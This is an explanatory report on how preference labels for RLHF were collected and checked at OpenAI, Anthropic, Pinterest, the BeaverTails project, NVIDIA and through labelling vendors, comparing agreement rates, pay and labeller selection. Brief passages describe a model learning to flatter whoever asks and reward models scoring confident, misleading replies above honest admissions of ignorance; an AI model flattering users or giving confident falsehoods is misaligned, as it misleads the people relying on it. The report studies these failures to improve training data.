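The researchers had a confidence value for each comparison and an agreement rate for each labeller, so they could easily find the least reliable labels. Leaving these out generally made the reward model worse. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than omitting them. Leaving out the labellers who agreed least with the researchers did not help either.

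This is less surprising given that even a weaker labeller's labels carry some information, and OpenAI had already paid for them. Suppose one labeller picks the better summary 85% of the time and another 65% of the time, with random errors. By the standard measure from information theory, the weaker labeller's labels each carry about a sixth as much information as the stronger one's. Stiennon and colleagues also found that doubling the number of labels raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so a filter that discards half the data has to improve label quality enough to offset a loss of about that size.

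The result applies to people who had already passed training and kept their jobs. It does not show that a team can skip screening and rely on the reward model to compensate for noisy labels, since an unscreened group might include people who guess or who share a wrong idea of the task. The test also measured only how accurately the reward model predicted unseen labels from the same group of people, so a model that reproduced a bias shared by the whole group would have scored well.

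### Three votes on one comparison

Another way to improve labels is to ask several people and take the majority. Stiennon and colleagues tried this on the part of the training data where enough labellers had judged the same pairs. A single labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three agreed 77%.

Voting should have helped more if the labellers' mistakes had been independent. The majority matches the researcher when all three labellers do or when exactly two of them do:

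0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 = 0.37 + 0.44 = 0.81

The gain would then have been nine points, but it was five. At least three possible explanations can each account for most or all of the gap.

Labellers may make the same errors. Suppose on a fifth of the pairs every labeller prefers the summary that the researchers reject, and on the rest each labeller matches the researchers 90% of the time. One labeller then agrees with the researchers on 72% of all pairs, and the majority agrees with them on 78%.

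The pairs may also differ in difficulty. If labellers agree with the researchers on 88% of the easy half and 56% of the hard half, the average is again 72%. Taking the majority vote of three labellers raises agreement to 96% on the easy half, which had little room to improve, and to only 59% on the hard half, because the majority of three near-random votes is still close to random. Overall agreement is then 77%.

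Or the researchers' labels may contain errors. Two researchers agreed 73% of the time on the baseline's summaries. If their errors are random and independent, each picks the better summary about 84% of the time, and even a perfect labeller would agree with a researcher on only 84% of pairs. Labellers who agree with such a researcher 72% of the time would be right about 82% of the time. The majority vote of three such labellers would be right 92% of the time but would agree with the researcher on only 78% of pairs.

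The measured 77% is consistent with all of these explanations, and all of them probably contributed. If the researchers' labels are noisy, voting improves the labellers' labels by more than the measured five points, but if labellers share errors, a fourth and fifth vote will add very little. On the supervised baseline's summaries, groups of at least three labellers agreed with researchers 84% of the time (±3), compared with 78% (±2) for one labeller in the same measurements. The 84% is close to the maximum that the researchers' own inconsistency would allow, which suggests that their labels are noisy, though the margin of error is wide.

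OpenAI collected only one label for most comparisons because the researchers preferred to cover more pairs. With three labels per pair, the same number of labels would have covered a third as many pairs.

### Comparison with 2019

Raw agreement rose from 38% in 2019 to 77% in 2020, but labellers chose among four summaries in 2019 and between two in 2020, so the chance-corrected values allow a fairer comparison. The 2019 figures in the table are the ones Ziegler and colleagues give for Reddit posts, and the 2020 figures are for summaries from the supervised baseline.

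| Who is compared | 2019, raw | 2019, corrected | 2020, raw | 2020, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher and a labeller | 38 ± 5% | 0.17 | 77 ± 2% | 0.54 |
| Two researchers | 61 ± 5% | 0.48 | 73 ± 4% | 0.46 |
| Two labellers | 46 ± 2% | 0.28 | 69 ± 2% | 0.37 |

Researcher-labeller agreement more than tripled on this scale, and the margins are far too small to explain the change. Agreement between researchers stayed the same, but it should have risen too if choosing between two summaries, or reading the output of a better model, had made the task easier. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something that changed for the labellers. This comparison is rough, since the correction removes only the effect of guessing and not every difference between the two formats.

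There was also no sign of the separate standard that labellers seemed to share in 2019. They agreed more with the researchers than with each other on the baseline's summaries, and the two rates were almost equal across all the training data, at 73% and 72%.

The labellers favoured copied or longer text no more than the researchers did. Between summaries from the supervised baseline, labellers picked the one that shared more wording with the post 58% of the time, and researchers did so 62% of the time. Labellers picked the longer summary 54% of the time and researchers 56%. The labellers also gave poor ratings to the opening sentences of Reddit posts, which the labellers of 2019 had preferred to human-written summaries. In three examples that Stiennon and colleagues print, the opening two sentences received 3, 1 and 2 out of 7, and the human-written summaries 6, 6 and 7. Part of this reversal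 may be due to better human-written summaries, because OpenAI had removed very short and very long ones from the dataset.

The reward model learned the researchers' standard from the labels. The version with 6.7 billion parameters chose the same summary as a researcher 78% of the time (±4), about as often as a labeller did. Labellers preferred the summaries of the finished 6.7-billion-parameter summarisation model to the human-written ones about 70% of the time, or 65% after a correction for length. OpenAI again used the same group of labellers for the training data and the final evaluation, which weakens this evidence. The high agreement between labellers and researchers makes the problem less serious than in 2019, but only for readers who share the researchers' idea of a good summary.

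OpenAI released its comparisons and some of its code, and Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) later openly reproduced the finding that summaries improve with model size under this kind of training. Their models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model.

### How much of the improvement was due to the website

OpenAI changed nearly everything about its labelling at once:

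| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Labels due within 30 minutes, during training | Large batches between training rounds |
| Choice | Best of four outputs | Better of two, with a confidence value |
| Instructions | A few lines and about 100 examples | A detailed guide with ranked criteria |
| Training | Run by Scale | Run by the researchers, with immediate feedback |
| Contact | Through Scale | Chat room, office hours and video calls |
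| Standard for keeping labellers | Mostly check items answered by trusted labellers | Agreement with the researchers |
| Pay | Faster work earned more | Hourly wage |
| Screen | Scale's | OpenAI's website, with summaries shown before the post |
| Models | GPT-2, 774 million parameters | GPT-3 style, 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters |

No experiment separated the effects of these changes. Stiennon and colleagues attribute the better data to two of them, the move to batches and the "hands-on relationship" with labellers, and mention the website only in an appendix. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also attributes the 77% to the hands-on relationship. OpenAI's announcement lists the website, along with the training, the chat room and the calls, among the things that hiring contractors directly made possible.

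Some of the process did depend on software the researchers controlled. The site had to hide the post until the labeller had written an interpretation. It also gave people from three suppliers the same screen and put their answers in one database. Personal confidence thresholds and a shared pool of questions would have been awkward to run without this. These features were useful but mostly for convenience, and a capable labelling company could have provided many of them on request.

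Most of the other changes, such as paying by the hour, holding office hours, working in batches and dismissing people who misunderstood the task, did not need a new website. A marketplace might have prevented some of them by restricting contact with workers, so OpenAI's decision to hire people it could talk to probably mattered more than its decision to build a website. Training and selecting labellers against the researchers' own answers may well have contributed most, since it is the most direct way to raise agreement with researchers. The 77% agreement is therefore partly a result of selection, because OpenAI removed people who disagreed with it and then measured agreement among those who remained.

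Having labellers read the summaries before the post is the only feature of the screen that could plausibly have an effect of its own. To measure that effect, OpenAI would have had to give the same labellers the same pairs with and without this step. Google tested a new interface on summaries more directly in a 2023 pilot.

### What the labels cost

Stiennon and colleagues say that their procedure was expensive compared with earlier work. The training set took thousands of labeller hours, and ensuring its quality took "significant researcher time". They give no exact figures and do not say what the website cost to build. Every thousand hours works out to about 55 seconds for each of the 64,832 comparisons. A total of 5,000 hours, for example, would mean between four and five minutes per comparison, including any training and the written interpretations. At the pace OpenAI had asked of Scale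 in 2019, 60,000 labels would have taken twelve hours from start to finish.

The researchers wanted labellers to spend a similar amount of time writing excellent summaries, and to train a model on those, but they could not afford it. They therefore could not test whether several thousand hours from carefully trained people are better spent comparing summaries than writing them.

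## Anthropic's chat interface with Mechanical Turk workers, 2022

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, also built its own labelling interface, but about 80% of the data came from Mechanical Turk workers. Anthropic talked to its main labellers every day but, unlike OpenAI in 2020, did not train them to choose as its researchers would. Labellers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the project and explains why this figure did not worry the researchers much.

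### A conversation in place of a list

OpenAI's labellers had judged pairs of summaries that already existed. Anthropic's labellers wrote the prompts themselves and judged the replies as they arrived:

1. The labeller typed a message asking for help with anything that text alone could handle, such as editing a document or thinking through a decision.
2. The interface showed two replies from live models, sometimes two from the same model and sometimes one each from two models.
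3. The labeller chose the more helpful and honest reply on a row of buttons running from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B.
4. The chosen reply became part of the conversation, and the labeller wrote the next message.

A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. These could not have come from a list of messages written in advance, because each message after the first responded to the reply the labeller had just chosen. With four choices between two replies, a single opening message could lead to 16 different conversations. A fixed list would also have required Anthropic to guess what people want from an assistant.

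*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions a question inspired by John Schulman, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, about whether someone other than the prompt's writer should judge the replies, so that a model doesn't learn to flatter whoever is asking. The textbook adds that separating the two roles makes long conversations impractical, since they have to continue in real time. A separate judge would also have to infer what the prompt's writer wanted from the answer.

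The scale had no tie button. Instead, the instructions told labellers to press one of the two middle buttons if the replies were equally good or if both had serious problems. Anthropic discarded these comparisons, which indicated the weakest available preference, and gave all the others equal weight. It may have lost some information this way, since OpenAI had found in 2020 that its reward model generally got worse without low-confidence labels. But it also avoided training its reward model on weak preferences between two bad replies.

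A second version of the screen collected data about harm. Labellers tried to provoke the model into using toxic language or helping with something like a bank robbery, and they chose the more harmful reply. Each conversation continued from that reply and tended to deteriorate. This suited Anthropic's separate research on harmful behaviour, but Bai and colleagues believe it made it difficult to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advise other teams to continue from the better reply. The labels themselves were probably not the problem, since choosing the worse of two replies also identifies the better one. But because conversations continued from the worse reply, few showed a model handling a bad request well over several turns.

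### Replacing the models about once a week

Anthropic collected its comparisons in three stages, almost all of them with models of 52 billion parameters.

| Stage | What the labellers talked to | Helpfulness comparisons | Harm comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A model that behaved like a language model given sample conversations as a prompt | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same model, with a reward model picking from usually 16 candidate replies | 52,000 | 2,000 |
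| Online | Models trained with RLHF, replaced roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

Bai and colleagues wanted newer models in the interface because their reward models were less accurate when both replies were good. Such pairs are harder to tell apart, and the early data contained few of them, whereas a better model produces more. OpenAI had also tried to keep its labels up to date in 2019, by asking for each one within 30 minutes. Anthropic could replace the model behind the chat window without preparing a new list of pairs or changing the labellers' task.

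Several models often ran at once in the last stage, so the labellers' choices also showed which model they preferred. The researchers converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Elo scores and the reward model's scores both follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but on different scales. A difference of 174 Elo points equals a difference of 1 in the reward model's score.

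Labellers preferred the models trained with the online data to earlier ones. Bai and colleagues also ran an experiment that kept the amount of data constant, to check that the improvement did not simply come from having more labels. They caution that the workforce changed during the project and that the labellers probably got better, so some of the benefit they credit to newer models may have come from better labellers.

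### Choosing labellers by how they write

Anthropic began with US-based Mechanical Turk workers with the "Masters" qualification. It had also tried the general and international pools, where spot-checks suggested considerably lower quality. It did not study this difference systematically.

Roughly 20 of these labellers had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read their conversations to judge how sophisticated and varied they were, and kept working with the people whose conversations they liked. They banned a small number of others for very poor work. They also hired people on Upwork after a similarly light check. Around 30 selected labellers, about half from each platform, then regularly received the high-priority tasks. A larger group from Mechanical Turk worked less regularly, mainly on the harm task.

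The researchers selected workers for their writing rather than their choices between replies. Writing was easier to check, and the researchers conjectured that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also be better judges. But someone who wrote inventive prompts but chose carelessly between replies could have passed such a check. Labellers on the helpfulness task had a mild reason to choose well, since they had to continue the conversation from the reply they picked.

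The selected labellers did not closely resemble the public. Of the 28 who answered an anonymous survey, 20 had a degree and 23 were between 25 and 44. The 115 respondents from the larger group were older, and 82% of them were white, compared with 68% of the selected group.

### Pay by the task and by the hour

Mechanical Turk paid labellers by the task, which gave them a reason to finish conversations quickly, whereas Upwork labellers earned an hourly wage. The selected group had similar numbers of labellers from each platform, but those from Mechanical Turk usually supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons each week. The average Mechanical Turk labeller therefore produced four to six times as many comparisons as the average Upwork labeller.

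This gave most of the influence over the reward model to people with an incentive to hurry. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork, but Mechanical Turk was much faster, and they kept using both. They do not report how much of the difference in output came from shorter conversations and how much from longer hours. Longer hours need not affect quality, but hurried conversations probably contain simpler requests and less careful reading. Freelancers on OpenAI's 2019 project had taken a shortcut in response to a similar incentive.

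During the online stage, Anthropic also let Upwork labellers edit one of the model's two replies. The system then recorded the edited reply as better than the original, instead of recording a choice between the model's two replies. Editing takes time, so it suits hourly pay better than payment per task. Edits affected less than 10% of the online data.

### Leaving "helpful" and "harmless" to the labellers

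Bai and colleagues wanted to test a training method, not to define "helpful" or "harmless", and mostly let labellers interpret the words as they saw fit. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about as much benefit for the effort as a smaller dataset with stricter checks.

A pop-up window explained the task to labellers and stayed available throughout, and a longer page worked through examples. In one example, about introducing a new dog to a cat, a good reply recommends going slowly and giving each animal a safe space, while a bad one cites a made-up statistic. The page also says that the assistant should be polite, avoid irrelevant chatter and never claim to have looked something up. These instructions are more detailed than those Scale's freelancers got in 2019, but they have no ranked criteria like OpenAI's in 2020, and labellers did not have to match the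 researchers' answers to keep their jobs.

About 20 people had supplied most of the early data, which weakens the appeal to the wisdom of the crowd. Averaging many people's judgements works best when no small group dominates.

### Agreement of 63%

The researchers labelled about 320 comparisons from the test data and agreed with the labellers on about 63% of them. Bai and colleagues call this agreement poor. Corrected for chance, it is 0.26, compared with 0.54 for OpenAI's main figure of 77%. A sample of 320 has a standard error of just under three percentage points, so sampling error cannot account for the gap.

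Anthropic and OpenAI both had custom sites and shared chat rooms, so neither feature is enough to produce high agreement. The largest relevant difference is that OpenAI trained and selected labellers by comparing their answers with its researchers' answers. This suggests that training and selection, more than the website, raised OpenAI's agreement rate to 77%. The comparison is loose, though, because two summaries of one Reddit post are easier to judge by a common standard than two replies in a conversation on any topic.

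The sample was also unusually hard. The reward model predicted labellers' choices several percentage points less accurately on these comparisons than on the full test set. The model's predictions matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the labellers' did, even though it was trained only on labellers' choices. Training on many people's choices averages out individual mistakes, so some of the disagreement between labellers and researchers was probably random error.

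The reward model did much better on pairs with clearer answers, picking the right reply in 86% of a set of comparisons that Anthropic had written earlier to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. According to Bai and colleagues, another research group had reported that humans averaged 75% on the same set. A reward model can evidently learn much of what researchers want from labels that match the researchers' own only 63% of the time.

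### Why agreement was a poor guide to conversations

Check items and shared pools of questions work only if several people label the same comparisons, which doesn't happen when each labeller holds their own conversations.

Anthropic tried to get around this by having labellers review each other's conversations. Reviewers judged each pair of replies again and rated the conversation as a whole. But their agreement with the original labeller was a poor measure of a conversation's quality, because harder topics lead to closer choices. For example, if reviewers agree with 85% of choices on simple requests and 60% on difficult ones, a labeller who makes simple requests four times in five scores 80%, while an equally careful labeller who makes difficult requests four times in five scores 65%. Dismissing the second labeller would remove the most useful conversations from the data. Frequent changes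 of model made the scores even harder to interpret, since a new model could make the choices easier or harder.

The researchers also considered grading workers by how well they reviewed other people's conversations. Anthropic did not rely on these grades because they agreed poorly with the researchers' spot-checks of the workers' own conversations. The grades may have been unreliable. Writing a good conversation and judging one may also be different skills, which would undermine the conjecture behind Anthropic's selection method.

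### Strict calibration or loose instructions

| | OpenAI, 2020 | Anthropic, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Pairs of summaries of Reddit posts | Replies to labellers' own messages |
| Standard | The researchers' judgement, with ranked criteria | Mostly the labeller's own judgement |
| Basis for keeping labellers | Speed and agreement with researchers | Quality and variety of their conversations |
| Pay | By the hour | Mostly by the task |
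| Researcher-labeller agreement | 77% | About 63% |

OpenAI's approach lets researchers tell whose standard the labels reflect and find labellers who have misunderstood the task. Anthropic's labels show what can go wrong without it. Anthropic's longer instructions warned that the model often invented websites and asked labellers to check facts, yet labellers often preferred replies with broken links, which they could have tested in seconds. Bai and colleagues had not expected much fact-checking.

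The reward model had the same weakness. Its three most confident mistakes on Anthropic's test set all involved a reply that admitted ignorance and a polished one that was misleading. In the worst case, the first reply was that the assistant could not explain American presidential elections, and the second was a fluent account with the wrong number of electors. The reward model scored the second much higher. Anthropic's researchers had written that reply, and its style may have been unfamiliar to a model trained only on machine-written text. Still, if many labellers reward confident falsehoods, collecting more labels will not help. A few check items with dead links, followed by an explanation of the right answer, might have helped.

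Loose instructions are useful when nobody can specify in advance what a good reply to every request would be. Labellers brought their own topics and purposes, and the researchers spent little time on supervision. In a later test, labellers preferred the finished model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues warn against assuming this would hold for real tasks. The approach seems to have worked reasonably well for helpfulness, which the person asking a question can judge well. It worked less well for factual accuracy, since labellers often didn't know the answers to their own questions.

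### What labellers reported over Slack

Anthropic invited the selected labellers to a Slack channel and e-mailed them. OpenAI had used its chat room largely to explain its standard. Anthropic discussed difficult cases in its channel too, but labellers also used it to report faults in the system.

The workers alerted the researchers to bugs and performance problems, such as slow replies from the models used for rejection sampling. Slow replies lowered the hourly wage of anyone paid a fixed amount per task, which the researchers could not have learned from the completed labels. Anthropic raised the rate in response. It aimed to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage and often gave bonuses to Mechanical Turk labellers whose tasks had technical problems.

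The researchers also used Slack to influence what people asked. Partway through the project, they sent a list of ideas, such as requesting a summary in exactly two bullet points, or asking why machine screws are important when cooking pasta to see whether the model would object. They also suggested treating factual inaccuracy as a form of harm, so the labellers were not entirely free to interpret "harmless" for themselves.

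### What is known about Anthropic's methods in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has not published a comparable account of its current labelling. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), records the company's statement that its human-generated data comes from internal teams and various outside vendors. Anthropic did not disclose the vendors' names or the labellers' pay, and CRFM could not establish whether the instructions published in 2022 were still in use.

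People still choose between outputs. Stanford CRFM quotes Anthropic as stating in the Claude 4 system card, its report on those models, that workers on "data work platforms" help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Their choices are only one source of training signals. An Anthropic job advertisement lists reward models trained on preferences alongside rubrics, which are written scoring criteria, and rewards computed by a program.

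Other job advertisements suggest that Anthropic still builds its own labelling interfaces. Anthropic's *[PIP] Product Management, Human Data Platform* describes a team that makes "novel interfaces for data vendors to use" and expects the product manager to sit in on labellers' sessions. Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Engineer, RL Data Platform* mentions feedback interfaces that run continuously against live models, as the chat interface did in 2022. Advertisements describe what a company wants done, which may not match daily practice, but these two are consistent with vendors recruiting the labellers and Anthropic controlling at least some of the interfaces.

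Surge AI, one of the labelling vendors, claims in a marketing case study that Anthropic found it laborious to find skilled labellers and that developing labelling tools took time away from Anthropic's research. Surge AI has a commercial interest in this account because it sells a solution to both problems. It also says that customers can connect their own tools to its platform.

A newer project resembles the 2022 work in some respects. *Anthropic被曝雇1000名人类工程师训练Claude Code* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, relays a Business Insider report that about 1,000 software engineers were working through the labelling company Snorkel AI to improve Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They wrote prompts, compared code from two unidentified models and chose the version they preferred. Two of them said they earned $280 per task and that a task took about an hour. Payment by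 the task again rewards speed, but some submissions went through several rounds with Snorkel's reviewers, which makes hurried work less profitable.

A developer that uses a vendor may also not know what labellers have been told. beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*, a repost of another Business Insider story, describes a spreadsheet of websites that labellers on an Anthropic project should or should not use. Approved sources included Harvard University, and banned ones included The New York Times and Reddit. Anthropic said that it had not known the list existed and that Surge AI had written it without Anthropic's involvement. If labellers had been able to contact Anthropic directly, as they could in 2022, one of them could have alerted the company by asking about the list.

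## Labelling companies and in-house teams at BeaverTails and Pinterest

Working with labellers through an intermediary doesn't have to leave researchers as poorly informed as Anthropic was with Surge AI. Pinterest and a group at Peking University both used intermediaries, and in each case about 90% of the labels met the standard they were checked against.

### Three groups of labellers at Pinterest

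Pinterest is a website where people collect pictures of clothes, furniture and other things. Its Shop The Look service finds products that resemble an object in a picture. To test the service, labellers compared the object with a suggested product and graded the match as extremely similar, similar, marginally similar or not similar. The paper *Shop The Look* (Shiau, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports how three groups did on a home decor sample of this labelling.

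| Source of labellers | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 47% | 32.5% |
| Hybrid, an outside platform with a fixed pool | 49% | 26% |
| In-house team with an on-site expert | 95% | 89.5% |

Consistency is the average share of labellers who gave the most common answer. Accuracy is the share of labels that matched an expert's.

The first two groups did little better than chance. Someone who guesses at random among four grades matches the expert 25% of the time. If five such people judge each item, the most common answer gets about 50% of their votes on average. Shiau and colleagues don't say how many people judged each item, so a consistency of 47% or 49% may be no better than guessing.

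However, the labellers may not have been guessing. Someone who grades most products one step more generously than the expert will rarely give the same grade, but will still put the products in nearly the right order. Preference comparisons largely avoid this problem, so the in-house team's lead might have been smaller if Pinterest had asked which of two products was the better match.

The move from Mechanical Turk to Hybrid mainly made the pool of labellers more stable. Consistency rose by 2 points and accuracy fell by 6.5. Without a sample size, either change could be noise, but nothing suggests that keeping the same people was enough to teach them the expert's standard. Shiau and colleagues blame the lack of feedback from Hybrid's labellers, which made it hard to learn which cases the guide left unclear.

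The in-house team differed from Hybrid in many ways, including an on-site expert, a more thorough guide and group sessions on difficult examples. Pinterest could also trace each label to a person and retrain that person if necessary. The table therefore doesn't show what hiring in-house labellers would achieve without the extra training. The paper also doesn't specify whether the on-site expert supplied the accepted answers. If so, the 89.5% partly measures how well the labellers had learned that expert's judgments.

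Task difficulty also mattered. Mechanical Turk workers did well at drawing boxes around objects when there were few categories. On harder tasks they disagreed so often that few labels were usable, and those tended to come from the easier examples. A team that keeps only the labels workers agree on can therefore lose the harder examples, which it needs most.

### How the expert shortened the loop

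An unsure labeller on Hybrid could only pick an answer. Pinterest's researchers later saw inconsistent labels and had to work out what had confused the labellers before improving the guide.

In-house labellers could ask the expert questions and get answers while they worked. The expert worked with the researchers to refine the guide, then trained the labellers on difficult examples. Because the expert passed the labellers' questions to the researchers and brought back their decisions, each revision of the guide was quicker. The researchers also found unclear cases among their own models' apparent mistakes, some of which turned out to be gaps in the definitions.

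In 2020, OpenAI's labellers could ask researchers questions directly, in a chat room and during office hours. Pinterest's labellers went through an intermediary whom the researchers had trained and who was available all day. Shiau and colleagues report no costs, so the table doesn't show whether this arrangement would be worth the cost for a smaller project.

### BeaverTails and AIJet

In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a labelling company for a task much closer to ordinary preference labelling. They gave a language model thousands of questions written to provoke harmful answers. Labellers decided whether each answer was safe, then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

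The company, AIJet Data, supplied 70 full-time labellers and handled all contact with them. It chose them from about 200 candidates, who had to match the researchers' answers on at least 90% of a test. The labellers earned an estimated $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, roughly two to two and a half times Beijing's minimum wage of $3.55. The researchers had agreed to pay AIJet more than the market rate so that it could choose people for their qualifications.

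Finished work went through two inspections:

1. AIJet's quality team reviewed every item in a batch against the researchers' standards.
2. The researchers checked at least 10% of the batch and accepted it if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels. At least two researchers had to inspect a batch before rejecting it.

They rejected everything for the first two weeks, and AIJet urgently asked for meetings in person.

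The two sides disagreed about what makes an answer to a harmful question harmless, including whether a factual error makes an answer harmful and how an assistant should discuss gun control or the legalisation of marijuana. Labellers judged safety and ranked the answers in a single pass, and a safe answer always had to rank above an unsafe one. A wrong safety label also spoiled the ranking, so the researchers could not use much of the early data.

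BeaverTails split the task into two stages. In the first, labellers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and animal abuse, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. In the second, they ranked answers that already had safety labels.

The published guide settles the disputed points. Errors count as harmful only when they concern personal safety, law or morality. An answer that invents a Ukrainian election is therefore labelled safe, but one that wrongly reassures someone about eating salt is labelled harmful. A safe answer to a political question must be neutral and give both sides.

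Agreement in the inspections rose by about 15% after this change. Over two months it went from 60–70% to 88–92%, a gain of roughly 25 percentage points. The new task accounts for about 15 of those points, or about 10 if the 15% is a relative increase. The rest presumably came from practice and from the questions that AIJet collected from labellers and discussed with the researchers almost daily. AIJet therefore did some of what Pinterest's expert did, even though the researchers never dealt with labellers directly.

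### What the rise in agreement shows

When labellers apply a written safety policy, learning what passes inspection is much the same as learning the job, as long as the inspectors keep checking new cases. Labellers could not work out from good judgement alone that a false election result counts as safe, so they had to learn what the researchers had decided.

Some of the rise may still come from the new format, since most categories don't apply to most answers and raw agreement is high when one label dominates. Ji and colleagues don't report whether they measured agreement in the same way before and after the change. AIJet also had a strong reason to reach 90% and little reason to go further, and the final range includes values just above and below 90%. The researchers chose not to require 100% because they considered it unrealistic and likely to add more of their own biases to the data.

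Most items in the larger release had several labellers, so the agreement between them is a partial check on quality. They agreed on 81.68% of the safety labels. Two people who each match a common standard 90% of the time, with independent errors, would agree on 82% (0.9² + 0.1²). The safety labels look about as accurate as the inspections suggested, though AIJet's reviewers may be partly responsible for that.

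The rankings look much worse. Labellers agreed on 62.39% of helpfulness preferences and 60.91% of harmlessness preferences. If two people each match the researchers on 90% of comparisons, they must agree with each other on at least 80%. So the rankings may have fallen well short of 90% agreement with the researchers, the inspectors may have passed rankings they would not have chosen themselves, or the paper may count agreement on whole rankings, which is harder to achieve than agreement on pairs. There is some evidence for the last explanation. Agreement of 62% on pairs would limit even a perfect reward model to predicting about 75% of individual choices, but a reward model trained on the first, smaller release predicted 78%.

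The researchers could have learned more by labelling their sample before they saw the labellers' answers. A person who reviews a finished ranking may accept it as reasonable even if they would have chosen a different one. Even then, *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference data has no true label for each item and that people's tastes differ. A fixed pass mark is therefore easier to defend for safety labels than for rankings.

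Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer such questions without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. When they removed the most inconsistent labellers from existing data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. If some of AIJet's labellers had no settled view of what counts as harmless, they got one from the guide. Their later agreement would then be good evidence that the training worked, but not of what people generally consider harmful. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their labellers came from similar cultural backgrounds.

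### Buying preference data in 2025 and 2026

NVIDIA paid two companies to supply labellers for a large public dataset of preferences, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Scale AI supplied labellers for general, scientific and programming questions, and Translated supplied them for questions in languages other than English. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Three to five of them judged each pair of answers and explained their choices in a sentence or two. Specialist work required a relevant degree, experience in software engineering or fluency in the language.

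Labellers chose from six options, scored from −3 to 3 with no zero. Scale's labellers most often called one answer "better", while Translated's more often said "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale had trained its labellers, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgements. Easier questions in the multilingual set could also explain the difference. NVIDIA had written the guidelines, but its researchers did not know how the companies had trained labellers to use them.

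Wang and colleagues report agreement between NVIDIA's labellers as a weighted kappa of 0.89. Weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Before calculating it, they kept the three closest answers for each pair and dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart. With five labellers, at least three always favour the same side, and options on one side are never more than two points apart, so this rule can't drop the pair. Five people choosing at random would score between about 0.8 and 0.9 after the same filtering, so the kappa alone can't show that the labellers weren't choosing at random. They clearly weren't, because reward models trained on their choices scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a test on which the previous best was about 70%.

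Developers disclose much less about the data they do not release. Meta described how it screened labellers for Llama 2, but *Decoding Alignment* (2025) notes that the tests were for people who wrote example answers and may not have applied to those who compared outputs. Meta did not report their number or backgrounds.

Some projects now have several intermediaries between labellers and researchers. A writer using the name Katya described one to Dzieza, whose report for The Verge and New York Magazine appeared in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). She answered an advertisement from a recruiter called Crossing Hurdles, which led her to Mercor, a company that sells training data. Mercor put her in a Slack channel with several hundred others. Managers referred to the AI developer only as "the client" and didn't explain what the project was for. The project was suspended two days after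 she started and later cancelled. A shared chat room like this lets labellers talk to supervisors and each other, but they can't talk directly to the researchers unless the researchers are in it too.

OpenAI still uses outside labellers on a large scale. Cox's *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026) reports that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wanted, and then rate and criticise several responses. These summaries resemble the written interpretations on OpenAI's 2020 website. The contractors have detailed guides and Slack channels, and they also review each other's work. According to an internal document cited in Cox's *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), some OpenAI projects can include more than 10,000 contractors. Researchers could hardly hold video calls with each labeller at that size. A contractor who had worked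 for several AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose a response at random or deliberately picked the worst one.

Fast growth can also undo the stability that Pinterest valued. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert working for a major AI developer through one of these companies says her introduction to the job was isolating and had no human guidance. The developer soon cut the time allowed for each task, the labelling company withheld pay for tasks that took longer, and the workforce tripled. This is one anonymous account, but a labeller under those conditions has little reason to stop and ask about an unclear case.

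Developers have also changed what they buy. Dzieza describes professionals writing detailed criteria for a good answer instead of rating outputs one by one. A developer can then use the criteria to grade many outputs. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports a similar move from simple labels towards complete tasks, simulated working environments and programs that check results. Preference comparisons are now one product among several, so broad spending figures are a poor guide to how much developers spend on them. One such figure is the estimate that China's six largest AI developers spend $500 million a year with American labelling companies, which EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* attributes to Forbes.

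Buyers are also becoming stricter. 虎嗅网 reports that developers have begun to run ablations, training a model with and without a supplier's data to see what the data contributes, and that they blacklist suppliers whose data is a mess. An ablation tests usefulness directly and doesn't depend on agreement. However, developers get the result only after they have paid for the labels, and it doesn't show which instruction labellers misunderstood. AIJet's daily questions could show that while the work was still under way.

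## Google's 2023 pilot of a new annotation interface

The projects described so far changed the labelling screen along with the labellers, the instructions or the pay, so nobody could tell how much the screen itself mattered. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), a team at Google Research kept the same labellers and gave them a new screen. All six labellers praised its main feature, but they agreed with each other less than they had on the old screen.

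### The two screens

The six labellers worked in-house and had at least six months' experience judging summaries. Google paid them by the day, so a slower interface did not reduce their pay.

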